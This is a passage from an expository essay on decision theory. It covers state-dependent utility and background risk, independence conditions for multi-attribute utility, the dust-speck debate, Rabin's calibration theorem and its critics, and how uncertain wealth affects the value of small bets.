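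An uncertain background can also reverse which of two people is more cautious. Romer and colleagues consider how much average wealth a person would give up to be rid of one risk while keeping another, independent one. They use the standard measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, which is how sharply the utility curve bends relative to its slope. They prove that if one person is more risk averse than another at every level of wealth, that person will give up more, provided that at least one of the two does not become more risk averse as they get richer. They also give an example in which both become more risk averse with wealth and this result fails.

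Franke and colleagues study background risks that multiply wealth instead of adding to it, such as when a profit is in foreign currency and its value at home depends on the exchange rate at the end of the period. With square-root utility, such a risk doesn't change choices, because the utility of a profit x at exchange rate y is √(xy) = √x·√y, so averaging over y multiplies every utility by the same number. With utility −e^(−kw), where w is wealth and k is a positive constant, the risk makes a person more cautious if wealth always stays below 1/k and less cautious if it always stays above 1/k.

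Because of these effects, a utility function for money measured under one background may be wrong under another, even if the person's tastes haven't changed. None of the effects is an error in v.

### Tickets that depend on the price

The result fails when a lottery depends on the same facts that determine the value of the prize, as with Jones's ticket for a dry summer. In the wizard example with q = 1/2, one ticket pays $1 only if the wizard's price is $1, another pays $1 only if the price is $2, and a third pays $1 if a coin lands heads.

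| Ticket | Chance of $1 | Chance of immortality |
|---|---|---|
| Pays when the price is $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pays on heads | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pays when the price is $2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The objector is right about these tickets. All three give a 50% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, so any utility function for money alone gives them the same expected utility, 0.5·v($1) + 0.5·v($0). With the function derived earlier, this is 0.25, which is correct only for the coin. Choosing a different v wouldn't help, nor would a theory that treats probabilities differently but still depends only on the amounts of money and their chances.

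We can fix this by including the price in the description of the outcome. "$1 when the price is $1" gets a utility of 1, and "$1 when the price is $2" gets 0, as does $0 at either price. The expected utilities are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0, as they should be. These outcomes are still far from complete world states, since they leave out the weather, the person's health and what an endless life will be like.

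We can state generally how much to include. Split the background into a part s that goes into the description and a remainder r. The remainder can stay out if, once we know s, learning what the ticket paid tells us nothing more about r. In that case, we can average over r separately for each s:

v(x, s) = Σ_r π(r | s)·U(x, s, r)

The expected value of v(x, s) equals the lottery's full expected utility, by the same steps as in the earlier proof. In the wizard example, s is the price. Adding more facts to s is harmless in principle but takes more work, and omitting a fact gives wrong answers whenever it affects both the ticket and the value of the prize.

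Ordinary money raises the same problem. Suppose a farmer will have $36,000 after a good harvest and $4,000 after a bad one, and thinks the two equally likely. The farmer's utility is the square root of wealth in thousands of dollars, so it is 6 after a good harvest and 2 after a bad one. A ticket that pays $45,000 would raise the farmer's wealth to $81,000 or $49,000, and the utility to 9 or 7.

| Ticket pays | Average utility after a good harvest | Average utility after a bad harvest | Overall |
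|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| If the harvest is good | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| On heads | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| If the harvest is bad | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

The last three tickets have the same chance of the same prize, but the one that pays after a bad harvest is the best. Hildreth and Tesfatsion (1974), in *A Model of Choice with Uncertain Initial Prospect*, say that a venture like this has a kind of insurance value, because it tends to pay when things are otherwise bad for the person. They consider a risk-averse person who can choose how much to take on of a venture that breaks even on average. They prove that the person should take none of it if it is independent of their other prospects, and some of it if it gains only when those prospects turn out poorly and loses only when they turn out well. In the reverse case, the person should bet against it.

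### Dollars, yen and beliefs

Jones's tickets for the convertible were a poor guide to his beliefs about the weather, and bets on the wizard's price can be even more misleading. The ticket that pays when the price is $2 is worth nothing to the wizard's customer. Anyone who assumed that the customer values a dollar equally at either price would conclude that the customer is certain the price is $1.

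The farmer's small bets would mislead an observer in the same way. An extra dollar is worth three times as much to the farmer after a bad harvest as after a good one, because the square-root curve is three times as steep at 4 as at 36. For small stakes, the farmer will therefore give up nearly three dollars after a good harvest to get one after a bad harvest. An observer who assumed that a dollar was always worth the same to the farmer would conclude that the farmer puts the probability of a bad harvest at 3/4, when it is really 1/2. Hildreth and Tesfatsion show that two people can find a bet that benefits both whenever they would trade money between an event and its opposite at different rates. People who agree about the probabilities can therefore still gain by betting with each other.

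We know the value of a dollar varies in these examples because we wrote down the utilities. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used an example with two currencies to show that we may not be able to tell from choices alone which prizes have a constant value. A version with two exchange rates is enough to show the problem. Tomorrow $1 will buy either 100 or 150 yen, and anyone can change money freely at that rate. Suppose utility is proportional to money for the small amounts involved. Someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 100 and a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 150.

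If a dollar has the same utility at both rates, this person must think the rates equally likely. But because they can exchange dollars for yen, they are also indifferent between 100 yen if the rate is 100 and 150 yen if the rate is 150. If a yen instead has the same utility at both rates, then 100 times the probability of the first rate equals 150 times the probability of the second, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

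| | Dollar constant | Yen constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rate is 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the rate is 150 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Utility of $1 at each rate | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Utility of 100 yen at each rate | 1 and 2/3 | 1 and 1 |

Both columns predict the same choices among all tickets in either currency. For each prize and rate, the probability times the utility is 1.2 times as large in the second column as in the first, and multiplying everything by 1.2 doesn't change how the tickets rank. The columns might describe two people who make the same bets but hold different beliefs. The first shops in Ohio, where dollar prices stay the same whatever happens to the yen, and the second shops in Osaka.

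Decision theorists call a utility that varies in this way state-dependent. Nau writes the value of a prize in a given state as a single number, which combines the probability of the state with the utility of the prize there. To separate the two, theorists usually assume that the best prize has a utility of 1 in every state and the worst has a utility of 0. Nau calls this assumption "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", because scaling up all the utilities in one state has exactly the same effect on choices as believing that state to be more likely. The difficulty matters to anyone who needs to know what people believe, for instance to combine their opinions. Baccelli (2017) examines it as a problem for identifying beliefs through bets.

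An axiom called state-independence is meant to justify the separation. It requires an agent's preference between two fixed prizes to be the same given any event to which they assign nonzero probability. The person in the example satisfies this axiom if all the prizes are in dollars, and also if they are all in yen. With both currencies on offer, they violate it, since they prefer 120 yen to $1 at the first rate and $1 to 120 yen at the second. So the two currencies can't both have constant utility, but the violation doesn't show which one varies. Both might, for somebody who spends money in both countries.

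The ambiguity does not affect the value of a limited outcome in an ordinary lottery. Suppose a coin toss independent of the exchange rate decides whether someone wins, and the prize is either $1 or 120 yen. The shopper in Ohio expects 120 yen to be worth $1.20 or $0.80 with equal probability, which averages $1. The shopper in Osaka expects $1 to be worth 100 yen with probability 0.6 and 150 yen with probability 0.4, which averages 120 yen. Both shoppers are indifferent between the prizes, so an observer can correctly value a dollar against the yen without knowing which shopper is choosing.

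## When does a good add the same value whatever else happens?

An agent would not need to average a sandwich's value over backgrounds if the sandwich added the same utility in all of them, but the axioms don't guarantee that it does. In the running example of *Pinpointing Utility*, a sandwich adds 1 to a normal day, and a 30% chance of sun also adds 1. These numbers don't imply that a day with both is worth 2, the same as a 1/250 chance of being a whale, because the first is for a sandwich on a rainy day and the second is for a chance of sun on a day without a sandwich. Someone who learned as a child that bread in the sun is bad could agree with both numbers and still dislike the combination.

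nyan_sandwich nevertheless thought that some goods are independent in practice, and gave a test for sun and sandwiches. One lottery has a 50% chance of sun and a sandwich together, and otherwise gives neither. The other has a 50% chance of sun alone, and otherwise gives the sandwich alone. Both lotteries offer the same chance of sun and the same chance of a sandwich, and they differ only in whether the two come together. An agent is indifferent between them if

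½·u(both) + ½·u(neither) = ½·u(sun) + ½·u(sandwich)

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(both) − u(sun) = u(sandwich) − u(neither)

The left side is what a sandwich adds on a sunny day, and the right side is what it adds on a rainy day. The agent is therefore indifferent exactly when a sandwich adds the same value on both days.

Suppose that someone enjoys picnics and has these utilities:

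| | No sandwich | Sandwich | Sandwich adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sun | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sun | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The lottery that keeps the goods together is worth 0.5, and the one that separates them is worth 0.4. This person fails the test because sun and sandwiches are complements for them. They would be indifferent if having both were worth 0.8, and would prefer to separate the goods if having both were worth less than that. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, illustrate complements with left and right shoes, and substitutes with apples that lose value as the number of pears grows.

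### Three kinds of independence

A good is preferentially independent of everything else if the agent ranks sure amounts of it the same way whatever level everything else is fixed at. This condition still holds for the picnicker, who prefers a sandwich to no sandwich in any weather, but it fails for the person who likes sandwiches only in the rain.

Utility independence is the same condition for lotteries. The agent's ranking of lotteries over the good must not depend on the fixed level of everything else. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, points out that this implies preferential independence, because a sure amount is a lottery without uncertainty, but that the converse can fail. When the only question is whether there is a sandwich, the two conditions coincide, since anyone who likes sandwiches prefers a larger chance of one. They can come apart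 with three amounts. Suppose that someone eats alone on rainy days, but a hungry friend joins them when it is sunny:

| | No sandwiches | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sun | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sun | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

This person prefers more sandwiches to fewer in any weather. But given a choice between one sandwich and a coin toss for none or two, they take the one sandwich when it rains (an expected utility of 0.3 against 0.2) and the coin toss when it is sunny (1.25 against 1). So for them, sandwiches are preferentially independent of the weather but not utility independent of it.

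Additive independence is a stronger condition still. It requires the agent to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to each amount of each good, however they combine the goods. The sun-and-sandwich test compares one such pair. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example in which utility independence holds and additive independence fails. Being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. This agent always wants a better chance of health, whatever its wealth, and a better chance of wealth, whatever its health. But it prefers a single coin toss for both, with an expected utility of 2.5, to separate coin tosses for health and wealth, with an expected utility of 2.

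The three conditions let an agent ignore different things about the background. If sandwiches are preferentially independent of the weather, the agent can rank sure numbers of sandwiches without a forecast. Utility independence extends this to lotteries over sandwiches, as long as the lottery is independent of the weather. To see why, write the utility of x sandwiches in weather y as

u(x, y) = f(y) + g(y)·a(x)

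where g is always positive. Utility independence guarantees this form, because the agent must rank sandwich lotteries the same way in all weathers, and so the utilities can differ only in their zero and unit. Averaging over the weather gives a constant plus a positive number times a(x), which ranks the lotteries as a(x) does. The derived utility function v for a limited outcome normally depends on beliefs about the background, but here those beliefs affect only its zero and unit. This is why an exchange-rate risk made no difference to someone with square-root utility.

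The agent can ignore a connection between the lottery and the weather only if additive independence holds. If sun and rain are equally likely, a sandwich voucher that works only in the sun adds 0.25 to the picnicker's expected utility, and one that works only in the rain adds 0.15. With additive independence, the two vouchers would be worth the same. The wizard's tickets that depended on the price of immortality would also be worth the same as each other.

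### The additive form and the interaction term

Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, proved that an additively independent agent can simply add up the utilities of the separate goods:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The theorem requires every combination of amounts to be a possible outcome. It applies to goods of any kind, and the function only has to be a VNM utility. It need not be continuous, for example. With two goods, the proof applies the rearrangement we used for sun and sandwiches to every pair of amounts. The converse also holds, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of these depends only on the probabilities for one good.

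Utility independence leads to a slightly more complicated formula. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, considered two goods that are each utility independent of the other. Choose a base amount of each and give the pair of base amounts a utility of 0. Let a(x) be the utility of x with the second good at its base amount, and b(y) the utility of y with the first good at its base amount. Then

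u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + k·a(x)·b(y)

where k is a constant. The proof starts by writing down each independence condition as an equation:

u(x, y) = b(y) + g(y)·a(x)

u(x, y) = a(x) + h(x)·b(y)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

[g(y) − 1] / b(y) = [h(x) − 1] / a(x)

wherever a(x) and b(y) are not zero. The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so neither can vary, and both equal some constant k. Therefore g(y) is 1 + k·b(y), and substituting this into the first equation gives the formula.

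One combination of the two goods is enough to find k. For the picnicker, k is (1 − 0.5 − 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3), or 4/3. If k were zero, the formula would be additive. When a and b are positive, a positive k means that the goods are complements, and a negative k means that they are substitutes.

The formula can then value combinations that the agent has never considered. Suppose two sandwiches without sun are worth 0.4 to the picnicker. If utility independence still holds, two sandwiches with sun are worth 0.5 + 0.4 + 4/3 × 0.5 × 0.4, which is about 1.17. The person whose friend turns up on sunny days assigns the same utilities to the other outcomes but values two sandwiches with sun at 2. The formula gives the wrong value for this person because their preferences violate utility independence.

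The standard textbook on cases with more goods is Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (manuscript, 1975). As Bacchus and Grove restate its results, if every group of goods is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum of one-good functions or a product of them plus a constant. If only each single good is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is still built from one-good functions, but it may have a separate interaction constant for every combination of goods. An agent doesn't have to check every group, because Keeney's 1976 paper proves that if two overlapping groups are each utility independent of the rest, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap.

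With three or more goods, a sum can also represent preferences over sure bundles if every group of goods is preferentially independent of the rest and some technical assumptions hold. But that sum only ranks sure bundles, as *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains. For example, the product x·y·z of three positive quantities ranks bundles in the same order as log x + log y + log z, but the two functions rank lotteries differently. So an additive scale derived from sure trade-offs may not be a VNM utility.

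### Independence under conditions

*Pinpointing Utility* treats independence as a relation between particular goods under particular conditions. A sandwich's value to someone may not depend on the sun if they have no special feelings about bread in the sun and aren't already about as happy as they can be. But it will still depend on whether they are hungry.

Bacchus and Grove study a precise version of this idea, conditional additive independence. Sun and sandwiches are additively independent given hunger if they pass the additive test whenever the level of hunger is fixed. This is true exactly when

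u(sun, sandwich, hunger) = f(sun, hunger) + g(sandwich, hunger)

An agent with this utility function can value sandwiches separately from sun but has to keep hunger in both descriptions. Leaving hunger out can make independent goods look like complements. Suppose a sandwich adds 0.5 if the person is hungry and 0.1 if not, whatever the weather. If sunshine makes people hungry, with an 80% chance of hunger on sunny days and 30% on rainy ones, a sandwich adds 0.42 on average in the sun and 0.22 in the rain. The person would fail the sun-and-sandwich test with these averages, even though they don't care whether the two come together at a given level of hunger. We can't tell from the failure alone whether it comes from the person's tastes or their beliefs about what they left out.

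### Why the independence axiom does not imply this

An agent can accept the VNM independence axiom without valuing each good the same whatever else happens. The picnicker, for example, satisfies the axiom because they rank all lotteries by expected utility, yet a sandwich is worth more to them when it is sunny.

The axiom concerns prizes that exclude one another, like the glass of tea or milk, so it doesn't restrict the utility of having a sandwich and sun together.

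According to Fishburn and Wakker, economists in the 1940s were already studying when a consumer's utility is a sum over goods. Paul Samuelson, who worked on this problem, later proposed calling the condition on lotteries "independence" as well, because the two ideas are related. Mathematically, they are very close. A bet on a three-horse race is a list of three payments, one for each possible winner, much as a shopping basket is a list of quantities. Savage's sure-thing principle is that if two bets pay the same when the first horse wins, the choice between them should not depend on the size of that payment. If we replace the horses with goods, we get preferential independence for every group of goods.

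The justification for the lottery condition does not carry over to the goods in a shopping basket, because they do not exclude one another. Samuelson hesitated to accept that condition until after "much brooding" over the words "mutually exclusive".

A person can also pass every test like the one with sun and sandwiches but violate the VNM independence axiom. Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, describes a person who values a lottery over two goods, such as wine and milk, by taking the average square root of the amount of wine, doing the same for the milk, and multiplying the two averages. This person would pass the tests because they care only about the separate probabilities for each good. They satisfy the VNM axiom when the amount of one good is fixed, but can violate it when both amounts vary.

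But they violate it when both amounts vary. One unit of each good has a value of 1, and so do four units of wine with a quarter of a unit of milk. A coin toss between these bundles should be as good as either, but the person gives it a value of 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125. Fishburn's theorem therefore needs the VNM axioms as well as additive independence. Selden extends the independence axiom from single goods to bundles by adding the condition that replacing each prize in a lottery with an equally good bundle must leave the lottery as good as before.

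### The 1,001st dust speck

The objector was right that the axioms alone do not let us work out the utility of 1,001 dust specks from that of 1,000. We can assign any utility to each number of specks, and an agent who maximises expected utility will still satisfy all four axioms.

A rule requires a further judgement about whether specks in different people's eyes are independent. Suppose one coin toss gives a speck to both Ann and Bob or to neither, while another gives a speck to exactly one of them. Each person faces the same risk under either toss. If an agent cares only about each person's risk, however many people there are, its preferences are additively independent across people. If it also doesn't care who gets the specks, every speck is equally bad, so 1,001 specks are 1.001 times as bad as 1,000.

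Another agent might accept only utility independence for every group of people. If the agent is also impartial between people, the product form means that each further speck is d times as bad as the one before, for some positive constant d. With the first speck at −1, the results for three values of d are:

| d | Utility of 1,000 specks | The next speck adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −632 | −0.37 |
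| 1 (additive) | −1,000 | −1 |
| 1.001 | −1,717 | −2.72 |

The choice of d can settle the original question of torture against dust specks. If d is 0.999, each speck adds less than the last, and the total approaches −1,000 but never reaches it. Someone who gives fifty years of torture a utility of −1,000,000 will then prefer any number of specks to the torture. If d is 1, they will prefer the torture to more than a million specks. An agent with either value of d satisfies the VNM axioms.

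The objector also criticised the forum slogan "shut up and multiply" for encouraging people to calculate utilities that their ethics had never defined. Multiplying one speck's utility by the number of people assumes additive independence and impartiality, which are moral judgements that need defending. The shortcut for saving lives in *Pinpointing Utility*, which uses a 50% chance of saving twice as many, makes saving 2,000 people twice as good as saving 1,000 but does not determine the value of saving 1,001.

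The objector asks whether the step from 49 to 50 years of torture is larger than the step from 50 to 51. This question has a definite meaning in the theory, because the answer depends on how the agent compares 50 years for certain with a coin toss between 49 and 51. If the agent prefers the certain 50 years, the later step is worse, and if they are indifferent, the steps are equal. An agent who has no answer cannot compare the two lotteries, so completeness does fail in that case.

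## Can small sums of money be valued at a constant rate?

Multiplying the badness of one dust speck by the number of specks takes a moral judgement. With small sums of money, multiplication can instead be justified as an approximation. If a person's utility changes smoothly with their wealth, a small gain is worth close to its size times a constant. For wealth w and a gain x,

u(w + x) − u(w) ≈ u′(w)·x + ½·u″(w)·x²

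In the first term on the right, every dollar has the same value, u′(w), the slope of the utility curve at the person's present wealth. The second term, the main correction, grows with the square of the gain, so it is negligible for small gains.

Suppose that someone has $50,000 and that their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A gain of $2 is then worth about 1.99998 times as much as a gain of $1, and a 10% chance of $2 is worth about a fifth of a sure dollar. This person should clearly take the dollar. The constant rate remains fairly accurate for much larger sums:

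| Gain | Value, in dollars at the starting rate | Error of the constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $99.90 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $990 | 1% |
| $10,000 | $9,116 | 9% |
| $50,000 | $34,657 | 31% |

The objector's gamble is the better choice only if the second dollar adds more than nine times as much utility as the first. That can't happen on a logarithmic curve, however poor the person is, or on any other curve where each dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

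### Known and unknown prices

A known price can produce such a case, as with the $2 bus fare or the wizard who charges $2 for immortality. Considering smaller sums doesn't help, because the last missing cent would add as much utility as the last missing dollar. Valuing money at a constant rate is a good approximation only if the slope of the utility curve stays nearly constant over the range of the gain, and here the curve is flat except for a single jump at $2.

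Uncertainty about the price can make the rate constant again, as it did when the price was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars up to 100. If the range extends to $10,000, a sure dollar raises the chance of being able to pay by 0.0001, and a 10% chance of $2 raises it by 0.00002. The rate is then constant for large sums too, so a person with no money would be indifferent between a sure $5,000 and an even chance of $10,000.

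The possible prices don't have to be equally likely. If a person is exactly $1 short, the dollar is certain to help, while the gamble has only a 10% chance of helping. If they are exactly $2 short, the dollar is useless and the gamble still has a 10% chance of helping. The dollar is therefore better unless being $2 short is more than nine times as likely as being $1 short. That may be true for someone with $4,998 who suspects that the wizard charges in round thousands. If so, they should take the gamble.

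### Rabin's calibration theorem

A smooth utility curve could still bend sharply within $100, so smoothness alone does not establish how small a gain must be to be valued at a nearly constant rate. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that bending this sharply at every level of wealth would have absurd results. Suppose a risk-averse person, for whom each dollar adds no more utility than the one before, would refuse, at every level of wealth, a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Rabin's theorem implies that they must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000, whatever the possible gain.

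To see why, let r be the utility the person would lose if they lost $100. Since they refuse the bet, gaining $110 adds at most r. Now imagine that they are already $110 richer. They would refuse the bet there too, so another $110 adds no more than they would lose by giving back $100. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, so it is worth at most 10/11 of r. By the same argument, each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the previous $110. All possible gains together, however large, therefore add at most

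r + (10/11)·r + (10/11)²·r + … = 11r

Losses become more costly as they accumulate. The second $100 costs at least r, because the dollars a person has left are worth at least as much as the ones already lost. For the third, imagine the person $200 poorer. They would still refuse the bet, so losing another $100 costs at least as much as gaining $110 would add. Those 110 dollars are worth at least as much each, on average, as the first 100 dollars lost, so the third $100 costs at least 1.1r. The minimum cost rises by a factor of 1.1 with every second $100, and the total for $1,000 is at least

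2·(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641)·r ≈ 12.2r

This exceeds the 11r that an unlimited gain could add, so the person must refuse.

The result is absurd even if a person refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, considers a risk-averse person who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11 at any wealth up to $4,000. With $3,000, this person would also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $64,000. In *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem* (2005), Wakker calculates that if a person refuses the $10 bet throughout a $2,100 range of wealth, an extra dollar at the top of the range is worth less than 1/10,000 of its value at the bottom.

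The theorem strengthens the case for a constant rate. If a risk-averse person maximises the expected utility of total wealth and makes reasonable choices about large bets, they cannot generally refuse small bets this favourable. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, refuses the $100 bet only if they have less than $1,100. But the theorem doesn't apply to people who face known price thresholds, because they are not risk averse at every level of wealth.

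In practice, many people refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a 2006 study of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million. Of these clients, 71% turned down a hypothetical bet with equal chances of losing $500 and winning $550. Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler concluded from the theorem that expected utility theory is an implausible account of how people behave. Their critics replied that the theorem also depends on what counts as an outcome.

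### Total wealth or single gains?

The proof assumes that outcomes are amounts of total wealth. When we imagined the person $110 richer, we took the bet they faced there to concern a different part of the same utility curve. If outcomes are gains and losses, the person always starts from zero, and refusing the bet at a thousand levels of wealth gives us the same inequality a thousand times:

μ(110) − μ(0) ≤ μ(0) − μ(−100)

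Here μ is the utility of a gain or loss. The inequality restricts μ at only three points, so it has no implications for large bets.

This dispute is about limited outcomes, since a person's total wealth leaves out their health and much else, and "a gain of $110" also leaves out how much money they already had. Rubinstein points out that the VNM axioms don't require outcomes to be final wealth. He admits to being "more than a little confused" about what a final consequence is, since most people care about events after their death. He suggests that it might be whatever the decision maker treats as final in a particular context.

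Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2006), support the same reply with an example. In it, a change of y dollars has utility y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and 0.1 + 0.9y otherwise. A person with this function needs a possible gain of about $149 to accept an even chance of losing $100, so they refuse the bet for $110 at every level of wealth. But at even odds they would risk $1,680 to gain $3,412, or $10,000 to gain $24,760, and neither choice seems absurd.

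With this function, the constant rate fails at smaller gains than with logarithmic utility of wealth. A gain of $110 is worth only about 76 times as much as a gain of $1. The rate still works for the objector's choice, because $2 is worth 1.96 times as much as $1.

Rubinstein made a parallel argument about time to show that an absurd conclusion need not discredit expected utility. Adam, in the Garden of Eden, always prefers an extra apple today to two tomorrow if he has none today. If he has one, he would give up one tomorrow for a second today. These preferences seem merely impatient. But if they all derive from a single ranking of lifetime apple schedules, Adam would trade an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, for one apple now. Economists usually respond by letting Adam's preferences depend on the date from which he looks ahead, and Rubinstein thinks they could make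 a similar change for money.

The change has a drawback, which Rubinstein had described earlier in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, based on his response to a 2001 lecture by Rabin. Someone who already has $1,000 may refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, but if they start with nothing, they may prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both choices. If this person first received the $1,000 and then had a last chance to refuse the $10 bet, the theory couldn't predict their choice without a further assumption about which starting point they would use.

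Cox and Sadiraj's utility function produces this conflict, and somebody could exploit it. Suppose a person with this function expects a gift of $1,000. An even chance of $990 or $1,011 is worth about $1,000.49 to them, so they pay 20 cents to exchange the gift for the gamble. The giver hands over $1,000 and says a coin toss will decide whether the person returns $10 or receives another $11. If the person now regards the $1,000 as theirs, they will pay another 20 cents to cancel the toss. They end up with $999.60, but would have had the full $1,000 if they had done nothing. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that their models do not rule out such anomalies, but the two economists set the problem aside.

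A risk-averse person could avoid the conflict by having an exponential utility function for total wealth. Their attitude to a given gain or loss would then be the same at every level of wealth. But this brings back Rabin's problem. An exponential function that makes the person indifferent to the $100 bet also makes them refuse a 50-50 bet that could lose them $770, however much they could win.

Wakker argues that utility of income is the reference dependence of prospect theory, not a version of expected utility. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point that can shift between choices. Wakker considers this realistic as a description but irrational as a guide, because the same final wealth can have different values depending on how someone divides it into a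 starting amount and a gain. Reference dependence also makes no predictions until we specify the reference point.

According to Wakker, Rabin had already suggested the same explanation under the name of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A simple version counts each dollar gained as 1 and each dollar lost as 2. A person with these values refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth, but accepts an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain $2,100. They still value gains at one constant rate and losses at another, so they also prefer a dollar to a 10% chance of $2.

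Cox and Sadiraj replied to the appeal to loss aversion with a second calibration argument that involves only gains. If someone prefers a sure gain of x to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100, they would also prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any larger sum. This holds even if they evaluate outcomes as gains rather than as total wealth. Cox and Sadiraj derive similar results for prospect theory and leave open whether anyone has such preferences. Wakker thinks that people do not. On standard estimates for prospect theory, he finds that one preference pattern of this kind already fails at sure gains of $15.

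It is also unclear why a gain should be a separate outcome for someone who can save it, since a modest prize spread over many years adds very little to what the person can spend at any one time. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, combined choices from an experiment in Paraguay with survey data on the participants' incomes. When she allowed for saving, she could explain the choices only with coefficients of relative risk aversion in the thousands, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. She took this as evidence of narrow bracketing, which means making each choice on its own.

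If a person's starting wealth, w, is fixed, the two readings don't conflict. We can define μ(y) as u(w + y), which makes μ a VNM utility function for gains. Its shape may change with w, and a conflict arises only if we use the same curved μ at every level of wealth. Wakker accepts using gains to simplify calculations when the stakes are moderate, because he thinks rational behaviour is then close to maximising the average payout and the choice of reference point hardly matters.

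### Uncertain wealth

Rabin's theorem assumes expected utility, but abandoning that assumption does not remove the difficulty. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, derive similar results for general alternatives to it. Mu and colleagues go further and need no assumption about large bets. They show that, if a person's wealth is uncertain enough, three postulates cannot all be true:

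- The person refuses some small bets that are favourable on average.
- The person respects stochastic dominance. If one option gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching every possible level of wealth, they do not choose the other.
- The person takes into account the other risks they face.

The reasoning again relies on price thresholds. Suppose that someone needs their final wealth to reach a target T, and that their other wealth is uncertain and independent of an even bet to lose $100 or win $110. Winning gets them to T if their other wealth is up to $110 short of it, and losing puts them below T if their other wealth is less than $100 above it. The bet therefore raises their chance of reaching the target if the first situation is more likely than the second. If this is true for every target, the bet stochastically dominates refusing it, and anyone who prefers more money to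 less should accept. This holds whether their utility curve is smooth, kinked or full of jumps, and even if they don't maximise expected utility.

The main requirement is that the probability density of wealth not rise too steeply from one level to the next. Mu and colleagues calculated how large the standard deviation of wealth must be under three common distributions. The Laplace and logistic distributions allow for fairly frequent extreme losses but the normal distribution does not, so for the normal distribution the researchers assumed average wealth of $100,000 and a rule, such as bankruptcy protection, that stops wealth from falling below zero.

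| Even bet | Laplace | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $10 or win $11 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| Lose $100 or win $110 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| Lose $1,000 or win $1,100 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

For comparison, Mu and colleagues estimate that the value of $100,000 invested in a US stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Many investors therefore face enough uncertainty over a year to make the $100 bet worth taking.

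Without a floor on losses, the result depends on how likely extreme losses are. A person with exponential utility ignores independent background risk, so they should keep refusing any bet they would refuse without it, which seems to contradict the theorem. Mu and colleagues explain that, under the distributions in question, this person's expected utility is minus infinity whether they accept or refuse, so the two options cannot be compared. If extreme losses are rare enough to keep expected utility finite, a sufficiently cautious person with exponential utility can still refuse the bet. A floor on losses removes this exception, and it is a realistic assumption for people who can declare bankruptcy.

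Mu and colleagues think that, of the three postulates, people violate the third. They conclude that theories need some form of narrow bracketing to explain why people refuse small favourable bets. An agent who took account of its other risks would often have to value small sums at almost exactly the constant rate.

The same method applies to choices between two gambles. With enough background risk, the gamble that pays more on average dominates the other, and the objector's choice requires very little. As with the uncertain price, the sure dollar gives a better chance of reaching a given target unless being between $1 and $2 short is more than nine times as likely as being up to $1 short. If a person's other money follows a Laplace distribution, a standard deviation of 64 cents is enough to rule this out for every target, so anyone who prefers more money to less should take the dollar.

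But the uncertainty has to be about money the person can use for the purpose at hand. Someone at a bus stop may have a pension fund that gains or loses thousands of dollars a day, but if they can't draw on it before the last bus leaves, its swings don't smooth out the value of a dollar that evening. If they know the fare is $2 and they have no money on them, the 10% chance of $2 is still the better choice.

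## Can an event have a utility without any complete worlds behind it?

Getting a dollar gives a person almost no information about the rest of the world, but being turned into a whale for a day would give them a great deal. This led to a separate dispute under *Pinpointing Utility*, where a commenter pointed out that the post never defined "outcome", and that if an outcome is a whole world history, then "being turned into a whale for a day" isn't one. nyan_sandwich answered that the phrase refers to a probability distribution over all world histories that include the whale day and fit what the person has observed so far. Its utility is then the expected utility of the world, given that the whale day happens.

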